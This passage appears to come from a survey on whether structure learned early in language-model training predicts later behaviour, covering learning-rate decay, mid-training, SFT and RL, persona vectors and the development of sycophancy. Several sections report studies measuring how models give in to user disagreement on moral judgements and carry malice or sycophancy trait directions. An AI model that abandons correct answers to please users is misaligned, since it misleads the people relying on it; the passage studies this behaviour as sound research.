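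Manna and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck because it first learns which words tend to follow each other. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, while "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of English, so a model that uses only neighbouring words gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. The evidence that would correct this comes at the end of the sentence and depends on a much earlier word.

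The researchers judged that this explanation fitted 12 of the 14 persistent errors they considered suitable tests, and all 30 of the suitable correct cases. But they already knew the model's results when they read the examples and made these judgements. They had not yet trained a model on word pairs to check the explanation's predictions. Some of the other errors may come from the BLiMP test itself. For example, it contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", and "gone to" is a much more common phrase.

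The study is also only weak evidence that early training caused the later errors, although it is good evidence that the behaviour persisted. Misleading word pairs appear throughout the training data, so they could keep causing errors even if the first 6,000 steps had no lasting effect. A model of this size, trained on so little text, might also fail to learn the harder distinctions regardless of what came first in training. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with blurred images, by removing the misleading pairs only from the early data. If the errors still appeared, the early period would not be the cause.

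### Where the theory stops

The mathematical results are much less reliable guides to large language models. These models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, on noisy batches and with weight decay, all of which can break the constant ratios and differences in the linear solutions. Their inputs are not whitened. The upper layers also receive inputs that change as the lower layers learn, so there is no fixed table of correlations for predicting what a given layer will represent.

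More fundamentally, a linear network can represent only linear relationships, however many layers it has. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to networks with ReLU units, but what a transformer learns often depends on combinations of inputs. For instance, an induction head uses a match between the current token and an earlier one.

In Gopalani and Hu's task, a transformer copies one number and then adds neighbouring pairs. For the copied number, the input and output are strongly correlated, and the linear theory correctly predicts that the network will learn to copy early. For the sums, the correlations are close to zero because either number alone gives almost no information about the answer. The theory therefore predicts that the network will learn almost nothing about the sums, but the transformer eventually learned to add.

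## What later training changes after structure seems settled

A forecast from early checkpoints assumes that training will continue in much the same way, but language model training rarely does. Developers lower the learning rate, switch to a different mix of text, and then train the model further on example responses, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. Neither a persistence forecast nor a curve fitted to the checkpoints so far accounts for these changes.

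### Learning-rate decay

Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only at the end, and the effect can be abrupt. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) copied an 8-billion-parameter model at several points in one run and gradually lowered the learning rate on each copy. The copies finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and each one's benchmark scores rose quickly once its learning rate began to fall. In the next phase of training, scores rose sharply again when the learning rate started to fall after about 10 trillion tokens, particularly on school mathematics problems.

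A forecaster could apply a fixed correction for decay if it improved every run by the same amount. This seems to work for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a corrupted version of it. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that decay improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45% and did not change which training settings were best. In ordinary language models, the improvement seems to vary between runs. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), decay over the last 20% of training generally lowered the loss more in larger models and in runs with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The best settings before decay were not the best ones afterwards, so a run that is behind before decay can finish ahead.

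This is probably because high learning rates and small batches leave more jitter in the weights for decay to remove. *WSM* (2025) proposes merging checkpoints instead of using decay. Its idea is much the same as that of the checkpoint averaging described earlier.

The effect of decay on representations is less clear. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* compares small models whose learning rates fell to zero with models whose rates stopped at a higher value. Stopping higher always gave a higher loss, and the cosine similarity within the unembedding matrix also changed. The similarity between last-layer representations showed no consistent trend. Decay can therefore lower the loss without consistently affecting last-layer similarity, though this measure is coarse and could miss changes in individual features. A better test would use decayed copies like those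 in the LLM-jp run, computing the CKA between each copy and the checkpoint it came from to see whether similarity drops by the same amount at 2 trillion tokens as at 6 trillion.

In many runs, the effect of learning-rate decay can't be separated from the effects of other changes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose data mix changed and whose context length doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens when the learning rate began to fall. The loss dropped, but the paper notes that the curve does not show how much each change contributed.

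### A new data mix

Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller and more selective mix of data. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave seven base models about 27 billion tokens of this kind, mostly combining general web text with mathematics, code and science. They then applied reinforcement learning (RL) and compared the effects of the two stages on the weights and representations:

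| Model and stage | Size of weight change, relative to the weights | Weights that moved by more than 1% | Lowest CKA with the previous stage, mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, mid-training | 0.175 | 90.7% | about 0.63 |
| Granite-3.3, RL | 0.0003 | 4.1% | 0.9997 |
| Nemotron-H, mid-training | 0.112 | 97.3% | about 0.41 |
| Nemotron-H, RL | 0.0003 | 6.5% | 0.9993 |

So a fairly short stage of training on new data can undo much of the similarity that seemed settled after long pretraining. The error in a forecast that assumes the structure will persist also depends on the test inputs. On Wikipedia text, the final layers of the same two models kept a CKA of about 0.89 and 0.93, so a researcher who tested only on general text would have missed most of the change. But LLaMA-3.1 changed more on ordinary web text than on mathematics, so there is no general rule about which inputs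 will show the most change.

Runwal and colleagues also compared mixes with and without science data. Both moved the weights by almost the same distance, but in different directions. In Granite, the cosine between the two changes was 0.52, so the two resulting networks were about as far from each other as each was from the base model. After identical RL, the network whose mix included science data answered 52.9% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for the other. A forecaster could perhaps have predicted from other models how far the weights would move, but would have needed to know the mix to predict where they would end up.

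### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually disturbs representations more than RL does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares SFT and RL models that reached similar accuracy on a new task. After SFT, similarity to the base model was only 0.56 on a version of CKA based on nearby inputs, while RL left the representation largely intact. Without matched accuracy, the larger change after SFT might only mean that those models had learned more of the task.

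*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds a corresponding difference in behaviour between SFT and RL. Training a pretraining checkpoint on mathematics with SFT lowered its average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL barely changed it.

Fine-tuning can damage structure learned in pretraining even while performance on the training task improves. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, fine-tuned a robot-control model and tested how well its internal representation of an action could be matched to the right written instruction. This score fell sharply, partly recovered and fell again, never returning to the pretrained level of 62.7%, while success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout.

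A persistence forecast may not be good enough for every purpose, even though the changes under RL are tiny. LLaMA's success rate on mathematics problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6% during RL, although its CKA on mathematics prompts never fell below 0.9996. Runwal and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in each prompt, so RL could change what the model does at a few decisive points in its own solutions while hardly affecting that average. In the Tülu model discussed earlier, SFT and preference training raised the effective rank and RL lowered it, but this measure is also too coarse to show which abilities have changed.

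### Directions for character traits

Preference training changes how strongly a model expresses some traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied this in OLMo-3 7B. They had each checkpoint continue stories about characters with and without a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of correctness). The trait's persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding this vector to a model's activations while it writes should make it express the trait more strongly.

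Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Vectors taken from early checkpoints also worked on the finished, post-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the malice and sycophancy vectors fell during direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning reduced them little further.

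The earliest persona vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, though that is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. An early vector of length 1 therefore pushes the activations by 0.3 along the later direction and by 0.95 at right angles to it. It can still make a trait stronger, because steering needs only a push of roughly the right kind. In Stecher and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, by contrast, the network had to use old feature directions in place of its own, and it did worse with them than with none. An early persona vector is therefore useful evidence that a trait has a direction, but a poor forecast of the exact direction.

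Two models can be equally sycophantic on average but give in to users on different questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it is therefore too simple for sycophancy.

### Measuring which questions make a model yield

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the series of checkpoints leading to one released model. In the main test, the model read 240 short accounts of an action and had to judge each action morally wrong or acceptable. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy.

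Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position, and ran each account with both possible answers. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the answer ("Are you sure?"), or made a neutral remark, and the model had to answer again. The neutral remark matters because models often drop an answer without any pressure. OLMo-3 7B did so with an average probability of 0.46 at the end of its first pretraining stage.

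The amount of yielding is the average increase in the probability of switching when the user disagrees instead of making the neutral remark. The item map keeps a separate value for each account. If $p$ is the probability of switching, the value for account $i$ is

$$M_i=\text{average of}\;\Big[\ln\frac{p_{\text{opposed}}}{1-p_{\text{opposed}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{1-p_{\text{neutral}}}\Big],$$

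averaged over the two first answers, two wordings of the opinion and two orders of the answer options. Using log-odds prevents an account from looking resistant merely because the model already switches almost always or almost never.

Two checkpoints could have similar maps just because they are undecided about the same accounts. Huang and Cai therefore first predicted the released model's map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, and then added the earlier checkpoint's own map to the prediction. Their score is

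$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error with unpressured answers and map}}{\text{squared error with unpressured answers alone}},$$

calculated on accounts held out from fitting. If adding the map reduces the error from 100 to 85, the score is 0.15. A score of 0 means that the map adds nothing, and the released model itself scores 1. A low score doesn't rule out that the unpressured answers alone predict part of the final map.

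### The amount comes early and the pattern late

Huang and Cai followed three lineages closely, and yielding developed differently in each. In OLMo-3 7B, the amount of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the data began to include instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised the amount from 0.10 to 0.27.

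The score for similarity to the final map, however, stayed at or below 0.15 throughout pretraining in all three. Across 29 lineages, the base model (the network just before post-training) had a median score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. The table shows scores for four models trained from the same OLMo-3 7B base, based on a version of the map that covers all 13 kinds of pressure. For the "RL-Zero" models, developers applied RL directly to the base.

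| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero, mathematics | RL-Zero, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Best other model from the same base | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Own SFT checkpoint | 0.89 | 0.53 | none | none |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.91 | 0.92 | none | none |

In the two models with the usual post-training, SFT and DPO created almost all of the pattern the score measures. The order varied in other models. OLMo-2 32B developed most of its final map during RL, so a pattern may not survive RL even though RL typically changes the weights only slightly.

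The average effect of disagreement can stay the same while the accounts it affects change completely. Suppose that disagreement raises the log-odds of switching by 2 on accounts 1 to 120 and by 0 on the other 120. If training reverses the two halves, the average is still 1, but the model is now swayed on every account where it wasn't before. Early in training, a general habit of repeating the verdict the user has just given would be enough to make the model yield often. Where the model resists that habit also depends on how firmly it holds each judgement and how it weighs the user's opinion, and post-training can change both.

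There are two reasons the pretraining map can be useless for forecasting. In OLMo-3, the map never settled, and even neighbouring checkpoints had little in common. In K2-Horizon, the map persisted from one mid-training checkpoint to the next, with a median score of 0.60, but it still predicted little of the released model's map. That stability would have been a good reason to trust a persistence forecast, even though the forecast would have failed.

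These patterns are in behaviour, so the network might already contain the information internally. Huang and Cai tested this by adding the base model's internal activations to the prediction. This removed a further 7% of the error for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models and 17 to 18% for the 32-billion-parameter ones, but the method still could not predict most of the final pattern from the base model. They used a linear readout of one layer, so a better method might find more.

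The results for the RL-Zero models also depend on the conversation format. Huang and Cai mostly used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can follow. When they switched to the chat format used for released models, the base model's score for one RL-Zero model fell from 0.81 to 0.20.

The evidence that the amount of giving in appears early is weaker than the evidence about the pattern. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models generally give in much less than their post-trained versions and have a much weaker internal signal of the pressure. The paper tested a wider set of cues than Huang and Cai did, including casual hints and wrongly labelled examples, on questions the model had originally answered correctly. Huang and Cai supplied the first answer, which the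 model may not have given itself. A base model could well abandon a supplied answer more easily than its own, which might explain why the results differ.

### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that RL taught the models to check their work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often the word appeared in open models' solutions to mathematics problems over the course of training.

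In 18 runs that applied RL directly to a base model that did not already use "wait" regularly, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one model began to use the word regularly. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began to do so when developers fine-tuned them on written-out reasoning. This comparison is observational, and the models also differed in other ways, but the difference is very large.

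This is evidence of inheritance, though not from early pretraining. OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of its first pretraining stage and 4.03 times after mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. The jump in yielding that Huang and Cai found happened during the same stage, but the model already yielded to some extent before then, while it almost never wrote "wait".

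RL can also change an inherited habit, such as how often a model writes "wait". In the OLMo-3 run that went straight from the base model to RL, use of the word rose from 4.9 to 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. To test what the word meant, Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into some partial solutions. After RL, the model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the errors, up from 47.1%, but also after 25.4% of correct steps, up from 19.9%. With a different RL recipe, the same base model used the word no more often than before. A smaller model that had learned the word from 512 examples didn't use it once in about 3 million tokens after RL. We can therefore tell from the base model whether the word is available, but not how often the final model will use it, because that depends on the RL recipe.

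### An early peak during alignment training

Representations can also settle within a later stage of training. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint they treated the activations for 750 prompts as points in space. Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud by joining all points closer than a certain distance, gradually increasing that distance, and recording when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in.

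Malhotra and colleagues measured how much the record of loops changed between neighbouring checkpoints. The change peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, it peaked near step 20 of 300. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, more of the total change fell in the first third of training than when they shuffled the order of the checkpoints. The pattern also held across seeds in the three models they retrained.

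A forecast made after the peak should therefore be much better than one made before it, though not perfect, because the loops kept changing after simpler measures, such as the centre and spread of the cloud, had settled. As with sycophancy, the large early change was also nearly the same for different kinds of training, and the effects specific to each of the three objectives became distinguishable mainly toward the end.

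The study provides little evidence about what survives from pretraining, since it started from finished models. It also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The three base models refused about 2 to 3% of harmful requests throughout. Because this training barely changed an important behaviour, it is weak evidence about the heavier SFT and DPO that developers use for released models.

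### Predicting a post-trained model from its base

Coarse structure persists best, and models keep more of their earlier structure when later training is light. RL leaves the layout of representations almost unchanged, and a rough direction for a trait survives all of post-training. Finer patterns survive some RL-only training but mostly don't survive SFT and DPO. A pretraining checkpoint also can't show habits that come from data the model hasn't seen yet.

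A base model's overall ability is a reasonable guide to its ability after later training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints that solved more problems before RL generally solved more afterwards. Predictions are harder when the candidates are similar. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that perplexity, a standard measure based on the pretraining loss, was misleading about which would do better after SFT. The paper's alternative measures reduced the error rate by more than half.

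In *No Second Run* (2026), the checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first in its group before SFT and third afterwards, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. However, their average scores differed by only about 0.6 points both before and after SFT. Given how much scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, part of this reversal could be noise.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tried to predict which individual problems would benefit from post-training, mostly with RL. The study covers 18 post-trained versions of two small base models, tested on mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. Independent runs from the same base model improved on similar enough sets of problems that an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with each problem's average gain across runs.

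The base models revealed only a modest part of what later training would change. The best available signal, a larger model's success rate on the same problems, accounted for 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. The strongest signals from the base models themselves correspond to about 29% and 12%. The same signals accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, because a problem's final accuracy partly reflects how often the base model could already solve it. One of the two base models had already been trained on another model's reasoning, so it was not a pure pretraining checkpoint.

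A single existing post-trained model from the same base predicted a new run's gains better than the best base-model signal did. Its gains correlated with the new run's at 0.52 and 0.34 for the two bases, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the base-model signal. Some of that advantage came from calculating both sets of gains from the same estimate of the base's success rate. With separate estimates, the post-trained model still did better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 against 0.28 and 0.16. But this method requires someone to have already post-trained the same base, so it cannot be used during pretraining.
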